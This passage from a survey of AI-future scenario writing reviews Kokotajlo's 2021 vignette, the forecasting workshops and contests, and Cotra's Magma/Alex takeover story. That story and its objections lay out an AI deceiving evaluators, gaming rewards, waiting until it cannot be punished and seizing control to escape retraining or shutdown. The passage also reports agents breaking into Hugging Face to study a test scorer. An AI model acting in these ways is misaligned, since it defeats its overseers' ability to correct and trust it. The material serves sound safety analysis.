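Clarke also worked with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett on the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which asked researchers which scenarios they found most likely. In August 2020 they sent it to 135 people, mostly at AI safety or governance organisations, and 75 replied (56%). Earlier surveys had asked how likely a catastrophe was. According to Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people in 2012–2014 and found that philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields put the chance at around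 20%, and ordinary technical researchers at around 7%.

The sample suits the question of which scenario seems most plausible to worried researchers, but it can't show how worried AI researchers are in general. The survey also warns that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so its results should serve only as "signposts". For example, if influence-seeking systems seize control during a war, one respondent might blame the war and another the systems. More precise definitions would help, but some of the overlap comes from the stories themselves, because Christiano expected the two parts of his story to happen together.

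### The missing calendar

Kokotajlo's complaint about the lack of dates, durations and numbers is fair to the 2019 post and nearly fair to the 2021 one. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* gives one of its most important facts, the length of the transition to a world beyond human control, only in its notes. There Christiano guessed that the transition from a slightly strange world would take 3 to 30 years, and said he had roughly the 3-year case in mind. He added that the story would be much scarier if things went faster and significantly less scary if they went slower, because people would have time to solve the problems.

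Christiano could have used his own forecasts to date his stories. He told Filan that there was a 5–10% chance that AI would make most human work much faster within ten years, about 25% within twenty years and about 50% within forty. He expected one to five years between AI that doubles people's productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. Counting from 2021, this puts the median for the first change at about 2061, with human labour becoming obsolete a few years later. With dates like these, a reader could ask what governments would be doing in the years between and how large the economy would be. Kokotajlo had by then tried to answer such questions by writing a story one year at a time.

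## "What 2026 Looks Like" and writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on the online forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that wanted a collection of such stories for its strategy discussions. He had started the story at the AI Impacts workshop, where he spent a few hours on it. In an interview with Jasmine Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he guessed that the finished post took him about two months of half-time work.

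### Conditioning on the year before

Kokotajlo wrote the story forwards from 2022, working out each year by assuming that the earlier ones had gone as he described. He meant to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or the singularity, a point after which AI changes the world too fast for people to follow.

Conditioning on an event means reasoning as if it had happened, which can change a forecast a lot. Kokotajlo's 2024 had to follow from his own 2023, in which the hype was extreme and most of the new products didn't work. Disappointment was the natural continuation, so in his 2024 the hype begins to fade. Someone in 2021 who forecast investors' excitement about AI in 2024 without working through the years between might simply have extended a rising line.

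Kokotajlo thought most authors work backwards from an ending, and doing so affects the years in between. A writer who has decided that AI takes over in 2030 needs a 2029 in which some system is able to do it. From all the versions of 2029 that could plausibly follow her 2028, she will pick one of the few that contain such a system. A writer working forwards picks whichever version seems most plausible, even if the story ends up dull or without a takeover.

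Forward writing doesn't remove the author's opinions, though. Kokotajlo later wrote that the story added detail to trends he already believed in, and that these trends led to a takeover in 2027 and a singularity between 2027 and 2029. Even if he didn't choose an ending, his assumptions made some endings much easier to reach than others.

He also wrote this way because two people who both predict a "fast takeoff" may imagine quite different worlds, and a story from each would show where they differ. Writing can also change the author's mind. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a possibility sometimes looks less plausible once you write it down, because you find plot holes you can't fix. At other times each step makes sense, and you have to take seriously something you had dismissed.

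The story doesn't give the yearly GDP figures that Shlegeris had asked for. When a newsletter editor described the post as mostly qualitative, Kokotajlo said that he had meant it to be more quantitative, and he edited it to cover GDP and the computation used in the largest training run. In the story, AI's effect on GDP, if any, is too small to detect in 2024, and in 2026 AI still has not accelerated growth, just as the Internet did not. This answers Shlegeris only in part, because the published story ends before the economy starts to move from ordinary to explosive growth, which is the harder period to describe.

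### The five years

In 2022, the big technology companies train models about the size of GPT-3 on images and video as well as text, then adjust them to answer questions or hold conversations. Intellectuals consider the chatbots shallow, but people pay for them because they are fun. Programmers begin to combine many calls to a model into "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's term for systems in which each call does part of a job, but these aren't very useful yet. A user might ask for a USB stick, and the system would search for one, compare prices and buy it.

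Kokotajlo had evidently forecast the chatbot market without knowing how large it already was. The day after he posted the story, he learned that chatbots in China had 10 million active users and a market of $420 million a year, or about $42 per user, and he added a note about it.

By 2023, the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training one takes a year and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which revenue recovers within a year or so. Investors pour money into start-ups. Self-driving cars still don't seem close. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expect the world to pass some point of no return by 2030.

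In 2024, companies mostly refine the models they have. The largest training run uses about 5×10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the figure that *AI 2027* later gave for GPT-4. The United States and China are in a full contest over chips, with export controls and tariffs, but this hardly slows hardware progress, partly because AI now helps design chips. Chatbot growth slows because most people who want a chatbot already have one.

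By 2025 in the story, developers are more interested in making models run for longer before they answer than in making them bigger. A training run that cost a billion dollars in 2020 now costs ten million, because better methods have cut the computation a given model needs by a factor of ten and the price of computation has fallen by the same factor. Together, these changes cut the cost of training by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Kokotajlo started from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's rates, made them about 50% faster in the near term, and assumed that companies would be a bit less willing to spend than she expected.

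The model sizes don't quite fit together. The biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, and in 2025, when size has gone out of fashion, they already have trillions. The biggest model must have grown at least fourfold in about a year. Falling costs could have made this growth affordable, but Kokotajlo doesn't explain it.

Also in 2025, safety researchers set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, and some systems press a button labeled as killing all humans. The public is unconcerned, because other researchers can get the same systems to refuse to press it, or to explain that Islam is true. Kokotajlo told Collier that he included the religious example as a kind of control group. If you can get an AI to affirm almost anything, its pressing the button may not mean much.

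"What 2026 Looks Like" imagines that AI assistants finally work in 2026. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, the stock market goes wild, and chips run short again despite the new factories.

Propaganda takes up much of the story's last three years. In 2024, Russia uses language models to produce propaganda more cheaply, publishers let AI write and test many versions of an article, and American political campaigns train models on polls that measure which content shifts opinion. By 2026, the Internet has split into four territories, which belong to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. This is partly because small organisations can't afford to build their own large models, so they use Google's and accept its censorship. A Christian coalition builds a complete alternative, with its own email and payment systems, but its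 models are years behind.

Katja Grace objected that many older Americans still get their news from television and print. Kokotajlo conceded in a note that he had probably exaggerated when he wrote that most of America gets its news from social media, but he didn't change the story. The objection matters because AI-written posts can reshape politics as quickly as he describes only if most people read them. He later told Collier that he had been "probably just wrong" about propaganda, though he remained uncertain how large its effect had been.

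The 2026 section ends with "chatbot class consciousness", a play on the Marxist term. People ask chatbots millions of times a day what they feel and want. Companies adjust the training whenever an answer embarrasses them, and users lose interest if the answer is dull. The chatbots therefore learn to give consistent and interesting answers, in which they talk about pain, pleasure and an unjust system. Nobody can show whether they feel what they describe. Kokotajlo told Sun that he would not have thought about any of this if he hadn't gone year by year, asking how each development would affect the next. This is probably the best evidence that the method helped him discover something, since no trend in 2021 would have led a forecaster to consider the subject.

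### From Diplomacy to the assistants

The most important link in the story is between the 2025 Diplomacy result and the 2026 assistants, and Kokotajlo explained it in enough detail for readers to check.

He started from a weakness of the story's 2024 models. A language model produces each piece of text by something like a snap judgement. Developers try letting it write notes to itself and read them back, but the output drifts off topic and ends in gibberish. They can build an impressive demonstration of almost anything, but they can't make the system work reliably for most tasks.

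In 2025, researchers fix this by putting a large pre-trained model inside a bigger system, where most of the other parts also learn. They train the whole system by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a good result. Diplomacy suits this because players must plan several moves ahead and negotiate in ordinary language. A system that practised only against copies of itself might learn habits that fail against people, so the researchers build an attractive website to bring in human players, and a million join.

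In the story's 2026, developers train bigger models for longer on more games. These models combine a language model's general knowledge with a game-playing program's ability to pursue a goal. One product is a companion that plays video games with you and talks intelligently about them as it plays. The technology also works for serious economic tasks.

Predictions for 2026 can still come true if the step in 2025 is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2021 thought there was a 30% chance that training on games would produce capable agents by 2025, and an 80% chance of useful assistants in 2026 if it did. The path through games then has a probability of 24% (0.3 × 0.8). Suppose she also thought that if games failed, there was a 40% chance that assistants would arrive in some other way. This adds 28% (0.7 × 0.4), so her total for useful assistants in 2026 is 52%. If she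 then learns that games failed, she should lower her estimate to 40%.

Writing one year at a time hides the 28%. Once Kokotajlo had written 2025, he had to treat the Diplomacy result as a fact, so he could no longer include other routes to assistants in 2026. A reader who rejects the Diplomacy step can't tell from the story how likely Kokotajlo thought the assistants were without it.

Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, played as well as people in 2022, three years earlier than the story predicted. By the story's logic, useful assistants should have followed in about 2023, but they didn't. Kokotajlo soon noted that the achievement had generalised less than he expected. He also recalled that Cicero matched people only as long as they didn't know they were playing against an AI.

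Capable agents did arrive around 2025, but he told Collier that he had been "totally wrong" about how they would be developed. He had correctly predicted that developers would combine language models with the training methods of game-playing AI, but he expected the models to train by playing games. Companies instead used reinforcement learning on practice problems they built in mathematics, coding and web research.

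The predictions for 2026 depend on this mistake to different degrees. The investment boom and the chip shortage require only that assistants are useful, regardless of how developers made them so. The companion that plays video games follows from the use of games in training, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had got this prediction wrong. Most video games require a model to process a constant stream of images, which is very expensive, and the feature would bring in little revenue. He thought he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side.

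### What he claimed, and his challenge to critics

Kokotajlo's claim that he knew of no similarly detailed and clearly more plausible trajectory only compares his story with others. It would be true if he gave his story one chance in ten thousand and every other story he knew of one in twenty thousand. It would also be true if some of the others had the same chance as his, since he said only that none was clearly more plausible.

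A story should be compared only with others of similar detail, because adding details can only make a story less likely. "AI assistants become useful in 2026" is more likely than the same statement with a Diplomacy craze added, so without this restriction a vague enough story would rank above every detailed one.

The original title invited a stronger reading. A copy of the post that he put on another forum the next day is called *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021). A whole story can't have a median the way a date can, because possible futures that differ in their chatbots, elections and board games can't be put in a single order. At most, the phrase means he thought events were about as likely to move faster than in the story as slower. He later deleted the bracketed part, which he had added only so that other people could use the main title for their own stories.

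Kokotajlo wrote that anyone who later took the differences between his story and real events as evidence against his judgement should produce their own vignette from 2021. If it was about as detailed as his and more accurate, he would bow to its author.

The challenge is fair to a critic who claims he would have done better. Almost any forecast looks foolish in hindsight, so it should be compared with what other people were willing to write down at the time. One reader commented with his own list of predictions for 2022 to 2026, which took him half an hour and included models passing the multistate bar exam by 2023. Such a list can be compared with the story claim by claim, but it doesn't explain how one year leads to the next.

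But the challenge doesn't answer a critic who thinks nobody can usefully forecast AI five years ahead in this much detail, because that critic had good reason to write nothing in 2021. The lack of a rival vignette also isn't strong evidence that Kokotajlo was unusually skilled. He told Sun that probably dozens of people could have written something as accurate, but most of them were too busy building AI or trying to make it safe.

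### Why the story stops

Kokotajlo said in 2021 that he was posting the first five years to get comments that would help him write 2027 and beyond. In a comment written after ChatGPT's release, he said he had already had an unfinished draft of 2027, in which AI takes over. He had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to get the rest online first. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a blunter account in the April 2025 episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. In the draft, he said, AI was beginning to automate its own development, and the uncertainty was enormous. He "basically chickened out", deleted the last chapter and published what came before it.

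The difficulty comes partly from the method. Kokotajlo could write a plausible 2024 by asking what companies, governments and customers would do next, because he had decades of examples of how they behave. He had no such examples for a world where AI systems do the research and make their own plans. Someone writing one year at a time also has to choose one version of 2027 before starting 2028, and may have no good reason to prefer it to a dozen others.

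The missing chapter changed how people understood the rest. Kokotajlo complained that readers who expected advanced AI to take more than twenty years had found the story about right, without noticing that its 2026 would be strong evidence that something drastic was about to happen. He challenged them to name an ability AI would need to take over, or to speed up AI research, that the AIs in his story didn't already have in at least a weak but rapidly growing form.

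One reasonable answer is the ability to have good research ideas. In his account of 2025, AI systems produce mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage", with a single good idea about alignment that was probably luck, and he describes no improvement in 2026. He might have replied that one lucky idea is a weak form of this ability. But a takeover in 2027 would require rapid progress in research ability from there, and the published story doesn't show any, so readers who missed the implication were perhaps less careless than he thought.

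The few details Kokotajlo gave about the later years started an argument. He said the draft would probably have reached Dyson swarms, vast numbers of solar collectors around the Sun, in 2028 or 2029. A reader who expected AGI in the mid-2030s thought this physically absurd, and several people then debated whether machines dismantling Mercury for materials would melt. When Kokotajlo asked the reader for other disagreements, preferably about the years up to 2026, the reader said only that events escalated too fast, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about the years he hadn't published.

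In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander gave another reason for the missing sequel. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post, and while he worked there he was limited in what he could speculate about publicly. The job may well explain why he didn't return to 2027 later, but it can't explain why he left it out of the post or didn't finish it in the following year.

He did keep writing scenarios privately. He told Sun that while writing one at OpenAI, he realised that once one company is ahead and starting an intelligence explosion, the companies a few months behind it have a new incentive to call for regulation. He left OpenAI in 2024 and took up the story again with a team, which published it in 2025 as *AI 2027*.

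## Workshops and contests for writing AI futures

The workshop that produced Kokotajlo's story about 2026 ran online on 25 and 26 June 2021. He organised it with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, after a small trial some months earlier. According to Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021), participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, since the idea was to write down what they believed and then improve it. Anyone who didn't want to write could come just to criticise.

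Participants were to draft a future history, read one another's drafts, criticise the implausible parts, amend the drafts and repeat. Kokotajlo's two examples of useful criticism were the question "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and a request to explain why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build AI agents. An author can easily pass over both points in a sentence. Someone writing forwards alone can check each year only against their own sense of what is plausible, and the workshop gave part of that checking to other people.

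### The AI Vignettes Project

In October 2021, AI Impacts turned the procedure into a continuing project with five purposes:

- to check that abstract views about AI, especially predictions of extinction and proposals for a safe outcome, have plausible concrete versions
- to develop better intuitions about possible futures
- to notice themes that recur across stories
- to fill out the range of plausible futures with examples, and so reduce bias
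- to keep a collection for other people to use

A single story can serve the first purpose by showing that a view has a plausible version. The fourth purpose needs many stories spread across the possibilities, and AI Impacts admitted that it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection. If most volunteers happen to write about fast takeoffs, most of the collection will be about them, and a reader could easily mistake the volunteers' interests for evidence that fast takeoffs are likely.

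Authors were to keep revising until "realism critiques subside". Critiques can also subside because the critics share the author's assumptions or lose interest, or because the author deletes the detail they objected to and so makes the story vaguer.

The project seems to have stayed small, as its description still listed only two small workshops when AI Impacts updated it in August 2022. Its collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), mixes the project's own drafts, usually open to comments, with mainstream entertainment and other people's attempts to understand the future of AI. AI Impacts generally included a work if enough of it was plausible or "correctly evocative", so a story's inclusion doesn't mean anyone thought it likely.

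### What criticism changed in one story

Later in 2021, Kokotajlo wrote fourteen numbered comments on a story by another LessWrong user. In the story, AI improves mainly by getting bigger. Generated videos crowd people out of social media, Google's AI produces business software from a written description, and an unknown trader starts beating the world's most successful hedge fund. OpenAI then trains a model called Codex 4 with every precaution its staff can think of, but the world still ends.

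The draft had unemployment claims rising to levels last seen at the start of the Covid crisis. Kokotajlo estimated that the story automated between half a million and a million jobs in the United States, where more than a hundred million people work. Losing all those jobs would raise unemployment by less than one percentage point. The author, who had been imagining other changes that he hadn't written down, deleted the sentence. Kokotajlo also noticed that Codex 4 cost nearly a billion dollars, which implied that every earlier system had cost less and that the story had not yet reached 2025. The author called this a major error and changed the figure to over $10 billion. He also cut a passage on military drones and another in which Codex 4 suggests changes to its own code.

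He didn't add the dates Kokotajlo had asked for, because he didn't feel he knew enough to have a strong view on them. He also kept the abrupt ending, because he thought publishing his account of how the catastrophe might happen could be slightly dangerous. As a result, he admitted, the story strongly implied an ending he didn't consider very likely. Another reader complained that the story jumped from capable AI to AI that can remake the world, and he agreed.

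Criticism made the story more consistent, but three of these four changes were deletions. It could not make the author add the missing steps, which mattered most for judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### A contest with a fixed ending

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with both the risks and the benefits of powerful technologies, ran a contest that took almost the opposite approach. It asked for "worldbuilding", or creating a coherent and detailed fictitious world, but fixed that world's main features in advance. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* lists the premises. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. There have been no major wars or other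 global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

Entrants had to explain how their imagined world came about, using a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one statistic, such as a rise in GDP, for every year. Judges marked down entries that covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified those that covered fewer than ten. Entrants also wrote two stories about a day in someone's life in 2045, answered fourteen questions, including one about how their world had avoided an AI arms race, and made a picture, video or piece of music.

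The first prize was $20,000. FLI advertised over $100,000 in prizes, but those it listed at the launch add up to at most $70,000. The contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries, so it involved far more people than the AI Impacts workshops could have.

FLI stated that worldbuilding "is not prediction" and that entries need not describe the most probable future. The entries had dates and, when done well, a chain of causes, but entrants did not present them as realistic in the way that writers of dated vignettes do. They resemble the scenarios that Shell calls normative, because the writer starts from the ending. FLI hoped that some of the routes to these endings would suggest policies, and it reported that several of its existing policy initiatives had come out of a similar event in 2019.

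Critics questioned the premises as soon as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced them. In the comments on *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, one reader expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and concluded that no plausible story could follow the rules. Another reader answered with a calculation based on a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it ever doubles in two. Growth over those eight years averages about 9% a year. If growth reaches 9% halfway through, and "AGI" means the AI that exists at that time, then four years of the first doubling remain and the two-year doubling follows, so the world has more than six years before change becomes too fast to follow. This makes five years of AGI possible but, as a critic replied, it doesn't explain why the balance of power would survive growth like that.

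One of the organisers defended the premises as deliberately conservative, since they change AI but keep much of the rest of the world similar. FLI also added a note explaining that it wanted entrants to focus on how people might avoid wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives.

Kokotajlo did not object to hopeful stories, but he worried that entrants would reach a happy ending by assuming "easy mode" for factors largely outside anyone's control, such as the difficulty of alignment. He thought policies based on those stories would then fail. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about Covid. They would write about a less infectious virus and more effective masks, and a government that planned on that basis might impose lockdowns too weak to work.

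This can happen even if every entrant is honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, and that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. Then 24% of possible futures are good ones in which alignment was easy (0.3 × 0.8), and 7% are good ones in which it was hard (0.7 × 0.1). If entrants pick good futures in proportion to their likelihood, about 77% of entries will depict easy alignment, though alignment has only a 30% chance of being easy. Entries in which people overcome a hard problem would be more useful, but there would be few of them.

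Kokotajlo suggested that judges mark easy-mode entries harshly, and the organiser agreed that stories are more interesting when things go well through people's actions than through luck. Jackson Wagner, who took part in the same discussion, later became a finalist. His story relied on better decision-making institutions, such as prediction markets, and he admitted that it made adopting them look effortless.

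### The 75-minute scenario

In late 2024, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Jonas Vollmer led a 90-minute scenario-writing session at a conference called The Curve, as Dave Kasten, a participant, reports in *Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette*. The organisers gave participants a template, *[Your name]'s AGI scenario*, with 35 minutes to write about the period up to the first AGI and 40 minutes for everything after it.

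They had simplified it from a longer workshop, which Lifland and others describe in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*. In the longer version, participants wrote a scenario in five stages, ending with superintelligence, and discussed it in groups of three. Each reader estimated when superintelligence would arrive if the scenario came true up to a given stage. For example, a reader's median might start at 2040, move to 2031 after the second stage, and barely move after the third. The group would then know that most of the disagreement was about the second stage.

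Nearly all of the 23 people who returned a feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, though their satisfaction is little evidence of accuracy. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. When a student AI safety group tried the format, its organisers dropped the probability questions and thought it worked better without them.

The Curve template includes no round of criticism. Participants could share their scenarios, but writing took 75 of the session's 90 minutes. Criticism, which AI Impacts had made the core of its method, could come only after someone published a scenario.

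The organisers asked for each writer's "genuine best guess", in as much detail as possible, and warned that anything so specific would inevitably be wrong somewhere. A best guess is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo made for his 2021 story. But the writer also had to describe how AGI is created in "year X", so a participant who thought it wouldn't be created this century had no obvious way to answer. The first stage leads to an event the organisers had already chosen, and only the second has an open ending. The organisers also suggested a demanding definition of AGI, a system as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task while being faster and cheaper than human labour.

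In Kasten's scenario, Anthropic creates AGI in the first half of 2027 and calls it Shannon. OpenAI is about three months behind, Meta six, and Google nine to twelve. Superintelligence doesn't arrive until about 2037 because it requires enormous amounts of computing. Readers found the ten-year gap hard to believe, given how many companies and countries would be racing to close it. Kasten conceded that this was quite possibly the most mistaken part of the piece. He had written it as he was running out of time and wanted to provoke debate, so the date is weak evidence of what he believed.

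Kasten also explained that Anthropic wins in his story because its staff are slightly better at making frightening decisions together. He is a former McKinsey consultant and thinks an organisation's culture matters a great deal.

### Characters who think like the author

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general complaint of this kind on 14 September 2021, about an essay in which Christiano argued for a slow takeoff. Christiano had written that very powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and everyone was probably already alarmed. Yudkowsky asked whether this sounded like real history, or like an EA's daydream in which most other people "behave like EAs" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). EAs, or effective altruists, belong to a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence and argument, and its members include many people who worry about AI risk.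 Yudkowsky's example was Covid, which alarmed the world, though politicians did not even discuss most of what an effective altruist would have done about it. He thought it was pleasant to imagine a big event that proves your group right and gets its favourite policies considered.

Christiano's essay was an argument without characters, but the objection applies at least as much to vignettes, whose writers have to decide what presidents and chief executives do. The objection also works in reverse, since a world that ignores every warning until it is too late may appeal to someone who has spent years giving warnings that few people heeded. The objection is a reason to look for evidence about how governments behave, but it doesn't by itself show that they will do too little.

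Review by critics only partly answers the objection. Any careful reader can notice that a million lost jobs won't cause mass unemployment, but noticing that a president behaves like an AI safety researcher takes some knowledge of presidents. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of spotting such a mistake. If five critics judge independently, the chance that all miss it is about 17% (0.7^5). If they share the same picture of politics and so all spot it or all miss it, the chance stays at 70%.

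The AI Impacts organisers announced their workshop on LessWrong and held it in the forum's online meeting space, so most of the critics probably came from the same community. Kokotajlo's sample question about the US government could make this problem worse, because a critic who expects a government to act may persuade an author to add a reaction that a real government wouldn't have.

FLI deliberately looked for people beyond its usual network, so its contest suggests what happens when more outsiders take part. Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many entries were about large corporations and the climate, while many entrants didn't seem to realise that alignment might be hard. They apparently brought the worries of their own circles. A mixed group of critics could correct some of these biases, but only if its members read and challenged one another's stories. The team behind *AI 2027* later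 used another approach, running tabletop exercises in which someone other than the author decided what each government did.

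## Stories about one laboratory's training run, 2022–2023

The workshop writers had to decide what governments, companies and the public would do over many years. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote about one company, one AI model and one way of training it. In July 2022 she published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which argues that this way of training would probably end in an AI takeover unless people took specific steps to prevent one. Cotra stops at nearly every event in the story to explain why she expects it.

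She wrote that the story was very unlikely to happen exactly as told, and she expected advanced AI to arrive more slowly and from many specialised systems. But she thought a more realistic version would reach much the same conclusions unless it changed one of her three main assumptions. Like Christiano's, hers is a failure story, but it gives far more detail about the training.

### Magma and Alex

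Cotra calls the company Magma. It wants to build "transformative" AI, meaning AI that speeds up science and technology enough to create a qualitatively different world. Its model, Alex, uses a computer as a remote employee would, receiving an image of the screen and responding with a keystroke.

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to imitate what a person at the keyboard would do. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, such as solving mathematical puzzles, writing software and giving business advice. People score the results, sometimes relying on automatic measures such as the score in a game. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks". She chose it because companies already used every part of it, so a team with enough money and computing power could try it without inventing anything fundamentally new.

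The story rests on three assumptions:

- **Racing forward.** Magma trains the most powerful model it can, and doesn't stop before its models could defeat humanity.
- **Human feedback scales far.** Larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce AI that can do frontier research by itself.
- **Naive safety effort.** Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

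Cotra thought the second assumption was plausible and did not defend it. She made the other two to see what would happen without special care, because discussions of takeover tended to turn to how people would respond to warnings. Her claim that takeover is "more likely than not" applies only if all three assumptions hold. In the comments she put her overall probability of doom from AI at about 25%.

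### Five steps to a takeover

Cotra separates the premises of her story from the consequences she draws from them.

| Step | Status | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Magma trains Alex to be competent and to behave safely, as far as its evaluators can tell | Stipulated | Racing forward and naive safety effort |
| 2. Alex becomes a creative planner that can handle unfamiliar problems | Stipulated | Human feedback scales far, and Magma wants this ability |
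| 3. Alex understands its own training, including the people who score it | Argued | Its tasks and training data are full of clues |
| 4. Alex "plays the training game", appearing safe while deceiving people when that earns more reward | Argued | Honesty sometimes scores worse |
| 5. Alex seizes control once people can no longer follow what it does | Argued | Nearly any goal is easier to reach that way |

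The third step, which Cotra calls "situational awareness", is the easiest to accept. Magma wants Alex to automate machine learning research, so Alex has to know how people train models. Alex also spends much of its training talking to people and receiving their scores. Cotra compares Alex to a literature student who knows how her professor's politics affect grading.

The fourth step depends on the evaluators' mistakes. If they believe something false, Alex will score better by agreeing with them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score higher by hiding it. Suppose that lying raises the score on 10 of 1,000 tasks. A model that always tells the truth and one that says whatever scores best do equally well on the other 990, so the second scores higher overall. Honesty can tie only if the training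 contains no case in which Alex can see that a lie would score better.

Magma could use better evaluators. For example, twelve-year-olds could judge how honestly Alex talks to nine-year-olds, fifteen-year-olds could judge how it talks to twelve-year-olds, and so on, until Alex learned that someone better informed was always checking. Cotra answers that Alex would know the chain has to end somewhere, so it would behave as if the best evaluators Magma could hire were always watching, and learn to mislead them.

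None of this is very dangerous in the laboratory, since employees and politicians also tell people what they want to hear. It becomes dangerous when Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to the internet and has them do research. Cotra estimated from the hardware that the copies would think much faster than people. Storing as much information as a human brain would take about 1,000 of the best chips of 2021, but matching the brain's computing speed would take only about ten, so a machine big enough to hold Alex would have roughly a hundred times the speed it needed. The copies improve chips and software, which lets Magma run more and better copies. Magma's staff are soon like someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022, and they can reward Alex only for crude signs of success, such as rising profits.

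Cotra argues for the fifth step by considering what Alex might want. If Alex wants reward, it can get the maximum permanently by controlling whatever determines the reward. People could never give it the maximum every time, because training works only if better results earn more. If Alex wants something else, it can pursue it more securely when nobody can retrain it or shut it down. Cotra considers it possible that Alex really wants people to stay in charge, but sees little reason to expect it. Like Christiano's influence-seeking systems, an Alex with almost any long-term goal would have scored well in training.

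Alex might also try too early and get caught. Under the third assumption, Magma then penalises the attempt and trains Alex further, which teaches it to wait until nobody can punish it. The story would go differently if Magma shut Alex down for good, but Cotra argues that this could be extremely costly because a competitor would probably deploy something similar.

### Objections to the argument

A commenter called TurnTrout argued that a system that learned from rewards doesn't necessarily want them, since neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward system and don't do it to themselves. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about what Alex, the model in her story, would want. Her claim was about behaviour. She argued that training favours models that work out how to get the most reward over models that always do the nice thing.

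Given this reply, it matters how often dishonesty earns more reward. Another commenter, Not Relevant, suggested that Alex would learn good habits, such as not hurting people, before it was clever enough to think about reward. If those habits earned nearly all the available reward, training would do little to replace them. Cotra answered that in almost every complex task, a model could do slightly better by covering up small flaws or playing to the evaluators' biases. The commenter found this "pretty convincing" but still wondered whether the pursuit of reward would take over Alex's motives completely or become just one of them, a question that neither Cotra nor the commenter had measurements to settle.

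Ivan Vendrov, also in the comments, argued that because training changes a model in small steps, its ability to deceive should also grow in small steps. Alex would be a bad liar before it was a good one, and Magma would catch and penalise the bad lies. One reader replied that Alex might consider lying early on, correctly judge that it would be caught, and stay honest until it was good enough at lying to succeed. Magma would then have no clumsy attempts to penalise. But this assumes, as the reader acknowledged, that Alex already cares about its score, so it does not rule out Vendrov's more hopeful possibility that early training would give Alex honest motives.

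Peter McCluskey expected Alex to be short-sighted, since Magma would prefer training that gives quick results. A system that cares only about the next hour has little reason to plan a coup. Cotra thought Magma would correct scores later. If Alex's business advice looked good in March but turned out badly in June, Magma would lower the March score and train Alex on the new one. Alex would then learn to care about the final score, which might be settled months later. McCluskey accepted that this came fairly close to what a dangerous system would need.

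One reader asked why Alex would subdue humanity at the end of the story when it needed only to control the data centre. In Cotra's account, Alex would also have to defend the data centre, and would be vulnerable until people could no longer take it back. She did not think this had to mean extinction. Another reader thought executives would be too afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity to release such a system. That objection has weakened, because companies were selling general-purpose agents by 2025, although none has handed its research to millions of unsupervised copies.

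The most general complaint came from a reader called Shiroe, who was dismayed that Cotra could hardly name an experiment on existing models that would change her mind. Cotra did describe one kind, in which researchers would show that a model can recognise red objects, reward it for approaching them, and correctly predict beforehand that it would approach purple ones instead. Repeated successes would show that people understand how training departs from simply maximising reward. She conceded that optimists would probably consider the test unfair, since they too would expect it to be very hard to pass.

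### What happened in July 2026

Cotra explained in 2022 that models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. GPT-3 could not consistently predict text describing its own design. By 2026 researchers had much more relevant behaviour to study. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. Cotra helped to publish the findings, which included that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

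This is good evidence for the third step, and for the part of the fourth in which capable systems break rules to get a better score. In one respect, events went further than the story. Cotra had considered open cheating, such as tampering with the computers that record the scores, more speculative than flattery. She had also left an escape from the laboratory out of the story, although she thought one was plausible.

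But the agents were taking a test, and their interest in the scorer does not show what training had taught them to want. They also did not behave like Alex, which avoids anything its evaluators might discover. If Cotra is right, penalising the cheating that investigators found could produce a system that hides its cheating better. The fifth step has not been tested, because nobody can safely give a model a real chance to overthrow humanity.

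### Why "soon" replaces the date

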